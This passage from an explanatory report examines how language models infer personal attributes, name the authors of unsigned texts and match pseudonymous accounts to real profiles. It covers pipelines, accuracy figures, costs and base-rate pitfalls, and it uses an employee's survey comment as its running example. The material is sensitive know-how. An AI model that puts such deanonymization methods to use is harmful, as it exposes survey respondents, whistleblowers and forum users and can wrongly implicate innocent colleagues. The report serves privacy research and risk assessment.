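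Newer models make such mistakes too, at least on short texts. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, each about as long as a survey comment. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. When six models had to match the answers to the writers, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Three others did no better than chance, although their stated confidence averaged 73% to 88%. When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without a list to choose from, the best was right only a third of the time, and Claude Fable 5 was right 26% of the time. Lee chose the texts because they contradict expectations, so the experiment shows how the error arises but not how often it occurs.

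Confidence scores are a poor safeguard for the person being profiled. Du and colleagues found that every fact AutoProfiler rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence looked right to two human checkers, but the checkers had only the same posts to judge from. In Lee's experiment, where the true ages were known, five of the six models showed no rise in confidence with accuracy.

A wrong guess can harm someone who didn't write the text. Suppose a woman writes a hostile technical comment about her company's software, and a manager asks a model who might have written it. If the model guesses that the writer is a man, the manager then suspects a male colleague, who cannot clear himself without finding the real writer. People who fit the model's stereotypes are more likely to be correctly identified, because its guesses about them are more often right.

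### Filling in the missing questions

A model can infer extra quasi-identifiers from the boxes a respondent has ticked as well as from comments. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census fields for 1,000 New York residents born abroad, such as area, income and citizenship, and asked it to predict another field. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on all five attributes tested, and for place of birth, income and sex it almost matched a statistical model trained on about 100,000 records. They chose fields known to help, so a typical survey would allow fewer such predictions.

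Attributes inferred from a person's posts can narrow a search to a few people. Du and colleagues picked the ten Reddit users whose inferred attributes looked most identifying and entered those attributes as search filters on LinkedIn, which left fewer than five profiles for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, but the study had no ground truth to confirm the match. The ten were the most exposed of 250 very active users, who had written 857 posts each on average. Across all 250, people who revealed sensitive matters such as health problems tended to give away fewer identifying details.

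Errors add up when an attacker combines several guesses. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models inferred personal attributes from the names alone on 263 X profiles. They got gender right 94% of the time and age group 35% of the time, but got all the attributes right only 23% of the time.

Suppose the employee who takes the yellow tram works at a company with 2,000 staff, and its survey asked only for department and sex. If 5% of staff work in her department and half of that department are women, about 50 people fit, and a guess has a 2% chance of being right. If 20% of staff work in Manchester and a quarter are in her age band, inferring her location and age from her comment leaves an average of 2.5 other people who fit. The chance of picking her is then 37%, provided both inferences are correct. At GPT-4's Reddit scores for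 location and age, both would be correct about 67% of the time if the errors were independent, so the overall chance is about 25%.

A stranger can't use her daughter's school year to identify her, because staff directories don't list employees' children. But if one in ten of the women who fit the description has a child in Year 11, a colleague who knows which of them do has about an 88% chance of identifying the writer without a language model.

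## Naming the author of a single text

A colleague could identify the tram commuter from the facts in her comment. People can also recognize a writer by habits of wording, as a teacher sometimes knows whose essay she is marking before she sees the name. Stylometry is the attempt to identify authors by measuring such habits. For most of its history, it could only choose among people whose writing the investigator had already collected. Language models take in so much published text during training that they can sometimes name the author of a page from its text alone.

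### Stylometry before language models

The classic case is the Federalist papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Historians disagreed for more than a century over whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to settle the matter by counting words. Sentence length did not distinguish the two men, because Hamilton averaged 34.55 words a sentence and Madison 34.59. Words tied to a subject were misleading, because either man would write "war" often in an essay about armies and rarely in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace called such words "dangerous for discrimination". They relied mainly on function words (articles, prepositions and conjunctions), which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the topic.

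The word that best distinguished the two men was "upon". Hamilton used it about three times in every thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand. A 2,000-word essay would therefore contain it six times on average if Hamilton wrote it, and a third of a time if Madison did. If the occurrences follow the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, the probability of finding none is e^(−λ), where λ is the average. This probability is 0.25% for Hamilton and 72% for Madison, so Madison would be almost 290 times as likely to write an essay of that length without "upon". The true factor is smaller because authors vary their rates from one piece to the next, and Mosteller and Wallace also tried a distribution that allows for this. They combined the evidence of many words, measured on 48 papers by Hamilton and 50 by Madison, and attributed all 12 disputed essays to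 Madison.

Choosing one person among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, tried to identify authors among 100,000 using posts from the web. Narayanan's *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) illustrates the principle with "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which different people use in different proportions. Each such habit provides a little information about the author, and the program combined many of them. Its first choice was right in over 20% of cases, and the right author was among its top 20 in about 35%. When it could abstain, precision rose to over 80% and recall halved.

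Both studies needed writing samples from every candidate. Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?* reports an average of 20 posts per author in the 2012 study. An employer who wanted to trace a survey comment this way would have needed writing samples from the whole staff and someone who could build the program.

### One text and no candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, without providing writing samples or a list of candidate authors. The model could not search the web or use any other tool, so it had to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. It returned a name, its evidence and a confidence level. The researchers sent almost all the texts directly to the companies' servers instead of using a chat or coding application,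 because in an early run a coding application had let the model see the account holder's e-mail address, which the model cited when it attributed that person's text.

Such a test means little if the model has already seen the text with its author's name attached. Desai and colleagues therefore used peer reviews whose authorship had never been public. Researchers write these reviews of one another's papers for scientific conferences, which keep the reviewers' names secret from the authors. One of Desai's colleagues had been program co-chair of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which gave him access to 15,136 of its reviews by 3,342 reviewers. He alone ran the experiments on them, an ethics board approved the study, and the paper gives only aggregate results. Six researchers also contributed 398 reviews they had written for other conferences and workshops between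 2015 and 2026. A model could identify the reviewers only by linking an unfamiliar text to what it had learned about them elsewhere.

The other four sets contain writing published after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 signed reviews from journals that print them, 120 papers on language technology, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The researchers removed bylines and similar giveaways. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its knowledge cutoff is June 2026. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right person or, for Reddit, the exact username. For papers, any co-author counted.

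| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
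| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The ICML figures count names as matching even if a first name is abbreviated or a middle name is missing. When the researchers required an exact match, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2% instead of 55.5%. They inspected the looser matches and found few false ones, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. Either score is impressive for an open-world test. A model could score well in the studies of age and education by always giving the most common answer, but not here, where the average reviewer wrote fewer than five of the 15,136 reviews.

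The score on journal reviews is low mostly because many reviewers used AI. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, labeled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the others. It named the reviewer for 78% of the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, so its success is not confined to machine learning.

The other private reviews come from only six people. Opus 5.5 named the two most senior reviewers on 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four on 23% of theirs. On Reddit, the most active users are the easiest to name, so Fable 5.2's accuracy falls from 31% to 24% when averaged over people instead of comments. The model named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

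The Reddit comments in the test already carried usernames, so the test exposed nobody. The risk is to someone who writes an unsigned comment elsewhere, such as in a survey, if a model links that comment to their Reddit account. The username may not identify them, but if the account has years of posts, an attacker can search them for the writer's city, job and family, as in the studies of attribute inference.

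ICML published a list of its reviewers, which makes it easier to work out who wrote a review. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 each of 2,000 reviews along with the 3,672 names on the list, and accuracy rose from 55% without the list to 76% with it. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84%, and the model identified about nine in ten of the writers who were listed. A staff directory could be used in the same way and is usually shorter, but the comparison holds only if the model knows something about how the people in the directory write. Most ICML reviewers have published papers, unlike the members of a typical warehouse team.

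In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and only five plausible authors to choose from. They chose this design after models often named people outside the dataset or gave incomplete answers. A random guess among five is right 20% of the time, so a score on this test is weak evidence of how well a model would do without the list.

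Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Desai and colleagues estimate that they spent about $2,700 on identifying human authors, excluding some runs. Five models each read more than 18,600 texts, at roughly three cents per text for each model. The web-searching agents used by Lermen and colleagues cost at least thirty times as much per profile.

### Writers the models know

Whether a model can name the person who wrote an unsigned text depends more on what that person has published than on what the text says. Fable 5.2 named the username behind 2% of comments from accounts that had posted nothing in the same forum during the previous year. The share rose with activity, to 13% for accounts with up to 50 posts and comments, 54% for those with 201 to 500, and 69% for those with more than 500. For fiction, the researchers grouped authors by the number of ratings their books had on Goodreads, a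 site for readers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile there, half of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by people with more than 10,000.

Recognition rates also differ by forum. Fable 5.2 recognized 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++ but 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favor writing about programming in their training data because they want models that code well. If so, an engineer is easier to identify than an anthropologist who writes just as much.

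Nobody outside the companies that train the models can inspect the training data, so the researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted well whether the model could identify that person's writing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 40 of the 71 stories by writers it rated as known, and 1 of the other 135.

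Ratings from one model also predicted the successes of another, presumably because the companies train on much of the same public writing. In a random pair of Reddit accounts, one that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it did not, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time. It is the more active account 78% of the time. Among ICML reviewers, publication and citation counts hardly predicted whether Fable 5.2 could name someone. A somewhat better predictor was how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of web text.

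A model seldom names a person it does not know, so researchers can estimate who is at risk before anyone writes anything by asking a model which names on a list it knows. This is also reassuring for most respondents to most surveys. But the group of people models do not know is shrinking. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out less than two months apart, and the newer model scored nearly twice as high as the older one on Reddit.

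Longer reasoning also helps a model name authors it knows slightly or not at all. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, using the lowest and highest reasoning settings. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 88% of comments from accounts it knew very well at either setting. For accounts it knew slightly, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%, though there were only 19 such accounts. For accounts it did not know, accuracy rose from zero to 8%. Longer reasoning seems to help here as it does with obscure facts, which models can sometimes recall by reasoning longer after missing them at first.

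Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000. Part of this difference may be due to who wrote the stories, because a long excerpt is more likely to come from an established novelist. The Reddit test excluded comments under 200 words, so the study offers no direct evidence about answers as short as the tram commuter's 40-word comment.

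### When to believe an answer

A model that names the right person a third of the time is of little use to an attacker who cannot tell which answers are right. Fable 5.2's confidence levels largely solve this problem. Across the four sets of published texts, it reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and it was right about 87% of those. It was underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%.

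An attacker who ignores every answer with a confidence below 25% raises precision from 27% to 87% and loses only about a fifth of the correct names. The trade-off was much worse for the 2012 program, which lost half of its correct names. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers.

Other models are less helpful guides to their own reliability:

| Model | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that were right |
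|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only one of the five models that anyone can download and run, was the most confident and the least accurate. This matters for people who might be falsely accused, because someone who wants to keep a search private may well prefer to run a model on their own computer.

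Another way to check a model's answer is to ask several times and see whether it changes. Fable 5.2 tried five times to identify who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It was right every time on 25% of them and wrong every time on 63%, but its wrong answers usually varied between runs. It gave the same name in all five runs for 404 comments, and 310 of those names (77%) were correct.

These precision figures depend on the base rate, here the share of writers the model could name. Suppose an open web poll collects 1,000 comments of similar length to the published texts, and Fable 5.2 could name ten of the people who wrote them. On the published texts, it gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence about 3.4 times per hundred texts. At that rate, it would wrongly name 33 of the other 990 people. Even if it named all ten correctly, only 23% of its names would be right. The rate might be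 lower for ordinary respondents, whose writing may not resemble that of anyone the model could name, but nobody has measured it. In a staff survey, the employer can discard any name that is not in the directory, which removes most of these errors without a better model.

### Style and subject matter

The 2026 models had the whole text, including its topic, opinions, technical arguments and references to other work, so Desai and colleagues did not measure recognition of writing style alone. Mosteller and Wallace wanted evidence that did not depend on the subject, so they discarded the word "war" and kept "upon".

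Citations are the plainest case, because reviewers sometimes recommend their own papers. Of the 1,559 signed journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the rest. Self-citation is a weakness in anonymous review, but a person with a search engine could exploit it too. It accounts for only about a quarter of the model's correct names on this set.

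To test how well the topic alone identifies an author, the researchers took 34 new papers that Pangram labeled as written by humans. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two people who work on the problem, one early in their career and one senior. One of the two was an author for four of the papers (12%). With the title and abstract, the share was 53%. When the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the share was 76%.

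The increase from 53% to 76% is eight papers, and recognizing the authors' prose could have added at most that many in this test. It probably added fewer, because the full text also contains the datasets a group uses, the methods it favors and the earlier work it builds on, since the researchers removed the reference list but left the citations in the text. The question also changed between the two conditions. A model asked who works on a topic may name the field's most prominent figures, while one asked who wrote a paper may look for clues to a particular group.

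The topic was much less useful for identifying journal reviewers. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. Dozens of specialists might have reviewed any one paper, and knowing who they are doesn't reveal which of them the editor chose. So the review must contain something that distinguishes one specialist from another. It could be phrasing, or just as easily an objection the reviewer often raises, a preferred method or a remark about the reviewer's own background.

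The models' explanations mention all of these. In one case Fable 5.2 combined the reviewer's description of their own field, a specialist view on a disputed question, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. For the ICML reviews, names tended to be correct when the explanation pointed to technical reasoning or earlier work, and wrong when it dwelt on the review's layout. This suggests that the models rely heavily on content, but the evidence is weak because a model's account of how it reached an answer need not match the process that produced it. Another model checked more than 5,400 factual claims in such explanations against web searches and found 96% of them supported, but a claim can be true without having influenced the answer.

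A cleaner experiment would follow the older design and compare several writers on the same unfamiliar subject, so that only their habits could tell them apart. Rewriting a text to disguise its style is a partial test, and it lowers accuracy without removing the risk of identification. If models identified writers by style alone, survey respondents could protect themselves by avoiding their usual turns of phrase. If models also use content, respondents would have to leave out the opinions and experiences that the survey was meant to collect.

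### Writers who tested themselves

Months before these measurements, several professional writers had tried the same thing on their own drafts. A journalist describes the best-known trial in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. In April 2026 she pasted unpublished writing into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, with the account's memory switched off. It named her from 125 words of a draft column about television and politics, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. It also named her from a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend who tried it on his own computer got the same result.

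Others repeated the experiment. A newspaper columnist, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that the model needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier to identify her, and 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), a blogger reports that three competing models all named him from a paragraph of each of two unpublished posts and one e-mail. None of them recognized any of four college application drafts of 332 to 602 words that he had written in 2003, the opposite of the journalist's result on the same kind of text. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports another success, with a passage from a book that one of its writers had published in 2019, but this trial is the least informative because the model may have learned the passage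 in training together with the author's name.

The larger study left open whether models recognize an author's style or rely on who usually covers a topic. The trials on fiction and schoolwork are better evidence of recognition by style than anything in the reviews or papers. A political columnist has no public record of writing romance, so a model that names her from a love story cannot be relying on who usually covers the topic. It might still be relying on her outlook and choice of details.

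These trials are poor evidence of how often a model can name an author. All the writers had published a great deal under their own names, and people whose trials failed had less reason to write about them. The samples are also tiny, so the blogger's results fit a wide range of true rates. A model that could name someone from only 37% of his paragraphs would still get three out of three about one time in twenty, and a model that could name him from half of his old essays would fail on all four about one time in sixteen.

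A self-test also measures only recall, not precision. A model that gave the journalist's name for every thoughtful essay by someone in her circle would pass any test she ran on her own drafts. She saw something like this when she tried passages by a close friend who had published little. Claude Opus 4.7 never named the friend, but it did name two other people from the same online chat group, one of whom was the journalist. With another friend's writing, it again named the wrong member of the circle. She concludes that people pick up habits of phrasing from those around them. In a workplace survey, a model could make the same error and name the colleague who writes most in public.

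Readers of the article offered other explanations. One pointed out that the journalist had long tested new models this way and had written about it, so the training data might connect the question itself with her name. Another could not reproduce the result at first, and noticed that the model was guessing from a list of favorite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, it repeatedly named the journalist. The result therefore did not depend on her own account, but his first attempts show how easily account settings can skew the guesses. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem by sending only the text, and they avoided relying on a single familiar name by testing thousands of reviewers.

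## Matching accounts and profiles at scale

A model can name an author from memory only if its training data included much of that person's writing. Matching also works for obscure people, because the attacker supplies both sets of data, for example an anonymous forum account and a list of named professional profiles. The model only has to judge which profile describes the same person as the account. In February 2026 Lermen and colleagues tested this on lists of up to 89,000 candidates.

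To check a match in such tests, researchers must know who is behind an account, but if they can easily find out, the account was hardly anonymous. Lermen and colleagues worked around this problem in two ways. They took people who had publicly linked their own accounts and had a language model remove the links and other direct identifiers. They also split individual users' posting histories in two and treated the halves as separate accounts.

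### From a LinkedIn profile to a forum account

In the first experiment, the attacker knows someone's name and career and wants to find their account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them in their Hacker News biographies. The candidate list contained about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts and always included the right one.

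Choosing one account from 89,000 takes 16.4 bits of information. For comparison, the researchers adapted the 2008 Netflix method, which gets this information from a fixed table, in this case 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. To score two profiles, the method adds up the weights of the attributes they share and divides by the total weight of all the attributes either one has. An attribute that appears in *c* profiles has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so an employer found in 9 profiles weighs about four times as much as a programming language found in 20,000. The employer provides about six times as much information in bits, so the formula undervalues rare attributes.

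The table also omits most of what people write. Suppose a LinkedIn profile lists a job at a Dutch firm that makes hospital software, and a Hacker News user complains about cycling to work in the rain and about a client whose wards still send faxes. A person reading both would see a possible connection, but the table has no column for faxes or wards.

In the language-model method, a model extracts a short biography from each user's posts, and an embedding search keeps the 100 biographies most similar to the LinkedIn profile. A cheap model picks one of these or none, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, compares the chosen account with the profile and gives a confidence score. The attacker ignores every match that scores below a threshold. The table shows recall at three levels of precision.

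| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 accounts and got four or five wrong. Search alone found about 43, and the classical method found one. Extraction alone doesn't explain the difference, because a language model also filled in the classical method's table for the Hacker News accounts.

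The classical method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of profiles, or about 50 people, which is far better than chance. But it could not distinguish those 50 matches from its hundreds of wrong guesses, so almost none remained when high precision was required. Search had the same problem to a lesser degree. The reasoning step improved both the choice of account and the confidence score, but the experiment does not show how much of the increase from 4.4% to 45.1% came from each.

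The figures at 99% precision are also less stable than they look. The threshold depends on only four or five errors, so one more high-confidence error can exclude many correct matches. In a separate analysis of list length, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall for what appears to be the same setting, compared with 45.1% in the table. At 90% precision, where the threshold depends on dozens of errors, recall in the two analyses differs by one percentage point.

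Recall falls slowly as the list of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. A straight line through the results drops about nine points for each tenfold increase in candidates, which gives 45% at a million and 27% at 100 million. The 89,000 accounts already cover Hacker News's active users, so judging the risk there requires no extrapolation. For larger sites, the estimates rest on a guess that the same slope continues.

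### Film fans in two communities

The LinkedIn experiment used people's whole careers. To see how much people reveal through a narrower interest, the researchers took 9,781 users who had discussed films during 2024 in both Reddit's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They tried to match each person's posts in the largest forum to their posts in the smaller ones. A model reduced the posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates.

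| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Most of this pattern follows from how much each shared film narrows the search. Picking one user from 9,781 takes 13.3 bits of information. A film that 1% of the users discuss supplies 6.6 bits and leaves about 98 people, so one shared film is rarely enough unless the two comments have something else in common, such as the same complaint about the same scene. Two such films would leave about one person, but most films that people mention on a general forum are popular, so they supply fewer bits.

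These results are much weaker than those of Ko and colleagues, whose agents matched up to 79% of Netflix users from two films. Ko and colleagues used a candidate list a tenth as long, did not require high precision, and had cleaner data. On Reddit, the model had to guess ratings from the tone of a comment, and a person may discuss a film in one forum months after mentioning it in another. The classical method also did well on the Netflix records, so its near-total failure in the tests by Lermen and colleagues is due more to the messiness of prose than to a weakness in the original idea.

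The film test probably overstates the risk to a casual film fan. The researchers dropped everyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common, because a method limited to films cannot match those people.

### One person's history, cut in two

In the third experiment, the attacker tries to link an abandoned account to its successor. Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into earlier and later halves and discarded everything written in the year between. The gap prevents matches based only on both halves discussing the same news or the same house move. The candidate list contained the 5,000 later halves and 5,000 from other people.

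Each half had at least 100 comments, and often hundreds. A model condensed each half into a list of lasting traits, such as a profession, a pet or a political view. The search ranked the right candidate first for about 60% of users and in the top 15 for about 80%. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then picked one of the 15, so recall could not exceed about 80%.

The researchers then ranked the proposed matches in a chess-style tournament. In each of 15 rounds, a small model compared about 2,500 pairs of matches and picked the more plausible match in each pair. Matches that kept winning were paired with stronger ones, and the researchers used the final ratings to decide which matches to keep.

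| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method (forums in common) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and search | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| With a choice from the shortlist | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| With the tournament | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision, choosing from the shortlist added four points of recall and the tournament added eighteen. The attacker already had most of the correct matches but had difficulty knowing which to trust. However, a tournament needs thousands of matches to compare, so it suits someone linking accounts in bulk but doesn't help a stalker with a single target. It also failed in the film experiment, where its recall at 90% precision was less than half that of GPT-5.2's own confidence scores, perhaps because a much weaker model judged the pairs.

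A match of this kind joins two pseudonyms and names nobody, but it exposes both accounts if either one leads to a name.

### Searching the open web

An attacker may have no list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues tested this open-world case by giving an agent with web search a description of a person, drawn from that person's posts, and asking it to identify the person. The subjects were 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model had removed the links, handles and project names that would have made the search trivial.

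The agent correctly named 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person for 25 and abstained for nearly all the rest, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Two smaller groups from Reddit were harder to identify. The first was 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names. After the researchers removed the names, the agent identified 13 of the academics correctly and 5 wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their résumés in a forum about software careers, it identified 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Without the links, many of them had left little beyond general remarks about software work. The agent's precision on this second group was 90%, but with only ten answers the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The researchers also tried the agent on released interviews, where they had to judge the matches by hand.

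Lermen and colleagues did not time a human investigator on the same task, but several of them later compared an agent with professional investigators. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names of consenting volunteers and had it answer intrusive questions about their families, relationships and whereabouts. The agent matched the professionals at about one-eighteenth of the cost.

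Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать*, a Russian news report on the study, describes how three private investigators worked on 88 questions about seven volunteers. In about four hours per person, they answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284. The agent did as well for $16 and answered 78% correctly on a $70 budget. The investigators were at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. The savings also depend on how deep the search goes. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), human experts needed only about 18 minutes to profile each target.

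The volunteers were identified to the agent, so the study did not measure how well it can name the writer of an unsigned text. The study matters to matching because the agent lowers the cost of building the profiles that anonymous text is compared against. Many employees have a bare LinkedIn profile or none, which leaves a matching program with little information about them. At $16 per person, an employer could have an agent research a staff of 200 for $3,200 and match a survey's comments against the results. Some of those results would be wrong. According to Antipov, almost 97% of the 89 volunteers who checked their full dossiers found at least one error, though a closer check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the statements were false.

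### When most people have no match

In all the matching experiments so far, every person had a true match to find, but real attackers rarely know whether the person they want is on the list. Lermen and colleagues accounted for this using the earlier formula for precision, *bR* / (*bR* + *bW* + (1 − *b*)*F*). Recall *R* and the wrong-match rate *W* depend only on people who have a match, and the false-alarm rate *F* only on people who don't. Researchers can therefore measure the three rates once and calculate precision for any base rate *b*.

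A hypothetical attacker has a recall of 30%, a wrong-match rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If everyone has a match, the attacker gives 30 correct names for each wrong one, so precision is 97%. If one person in ten has a match, then among 1,000 people there are 30 correct names, 1 wrong match and 9 false alarms, so precision is 75%. If one person in a thousand has a match, then among 100,000 people there are 30 correct names, 1 wrong match and 999 false alarms, so precision is 3%.

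The web-search agent's 90% precision could fall in the same way, because all 338 people in its test had a profile to find. The test did not measure how often the agent names someone when there is no profile to find. If it did so 7.4% of the time, the rate at which it named the wrong person in the test, its precision would be 47% in a group where one person in ten had a profile to find.

Lermen and colleagues did measure false alarms in the Reddit experiment. They added the earlier halves of 5,000 accounts whose later halves were not on the list, and ran the method without the tournament. They report a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. If so, an attacker could search a huge site where almost nobody is identifiable, and most of the matches returned would still be correct.

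The data cannot support a claim that strong. If 100 of a million accounts have a match, a recall of 9% means 9 correct names. For 90% precision, the method may then raise at most one false alarm among the other 999,900 accounts, a rate of about one in a million. The study had only 5,000 accounts with which to check that rate. If even one of them had produced a false alarm, the estimated rate would have been 200 in a million and the precision about 4%.

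The 9% figure must therefore come from a threshold so strict that none of the 5,000 accounts passed it. With an estimated false-alarm rate of zero, estimated precision doesn't fall as true matches become rarer, which would explain why recall in the researchers' graph levels off at around 9%. But a threshold set just above the highest of 5,000 scores will let through about one in 5,000 new accounts on average. At that rate, precision is again about 4% when one account in 10,000 has a match.

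The formula implies that, with a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 and no wrong matches, 9% recall at 90% precision holds only if at least about one account in 50 has a match. Zero false alarms in 5,000 trials is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 6 in 10,000, which would raise that minimum to about one in 18. Showing that the claim holds when only one account in 10,000 has a match would take a test on about three million accounts without a match, with no false alarms. The appendix repeats the calculation at other levels of precision, but neither it nor the main text gives error bars for the 9%.

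The false-alarm rate should also rise with the number of candidates, because a person who is not on the list is more likely to resemble someone on a list of a million names than on a list of ten thousand. The researchers measured false alarms on 10,000 candidates, and varied the length of the list only in tests where everyone had a match. Someone searching a whole site would face both rare matches and a long list.

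The LinkedIn result of 45% recall at 99% precision is therefore a reasonable estimate only if the attacker already has good reason to think the person is on the list.

### People who try to stay hidden

The researchers acknowledge that their subjects were probably easier to identify than most. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in a forum biography has no reason to avoid mentioning a former employer, and that mention remains after the address is removed. The model that prepared the profiles deleted personal websites, handles and code repositories, and replaced project names with general descriptions. It kept institutions, home cities, local businesses and colleagues' names, on the grounds that searching for any of these would not lead straight to the person, but a whistleblower would leave out most of them.

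One reader of the plain-language summary that Lermen and colleagues published online asked whether the results would hold for people who were actively hiding. The experiments don't test this. Splitting one person's history in two avoids selecting people who advertise their identity, but that person was not trying to sound like two people. Someone who uses a second account for a sensitive subject may avoid mentioning their hobbies, city or spouse there.

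Lermen and colleagues reply that these biases inflate recall but should not affect false alarms, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about those in the tests. That is plausible for sparse profiles, where a model can abstain. The argument is weaker for people who plant false details, because a model that relies on an invented city or job could confidently match the profile to a real person who fits it. Nobody in the tests did this deliberately.

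The extrapolations to larger lists have even less evidence behind them. For the split Reddit histories, the researchers fitted a line to results from lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and estimated a recall of about 35% at 90% precision with a million candidates. They call this a coarse estimate with large margins of error. The estimate also assumes that everyone has a match.

Language models might also recognize accounts from memory instead of reasoning about them, since Reddit and Hacker News are probably in most models' training data. The researchers argue that memory isn't the whole explanation, because longer reasoning improved the matches. That argument has weakened since February, because Desai and colleagues found in November that longer reasoning also helps a model name authors from memory. The early steps of the method do seem to work without memory, since the search compares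 summaries and needs no information about whose they are.

For Reddit and Hacker News users, it may make little practical difference whether a model recalled a match from its training data or inferred it, because the match is just as damaging. The difference matters more for writing that no model has trained on, such as a company's internal survey. If the matches relied heavily on recall, the Reddit and Hacker News figures overstate how well the same method could work on those survey comments.

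## Identifying people in released interviews and logs

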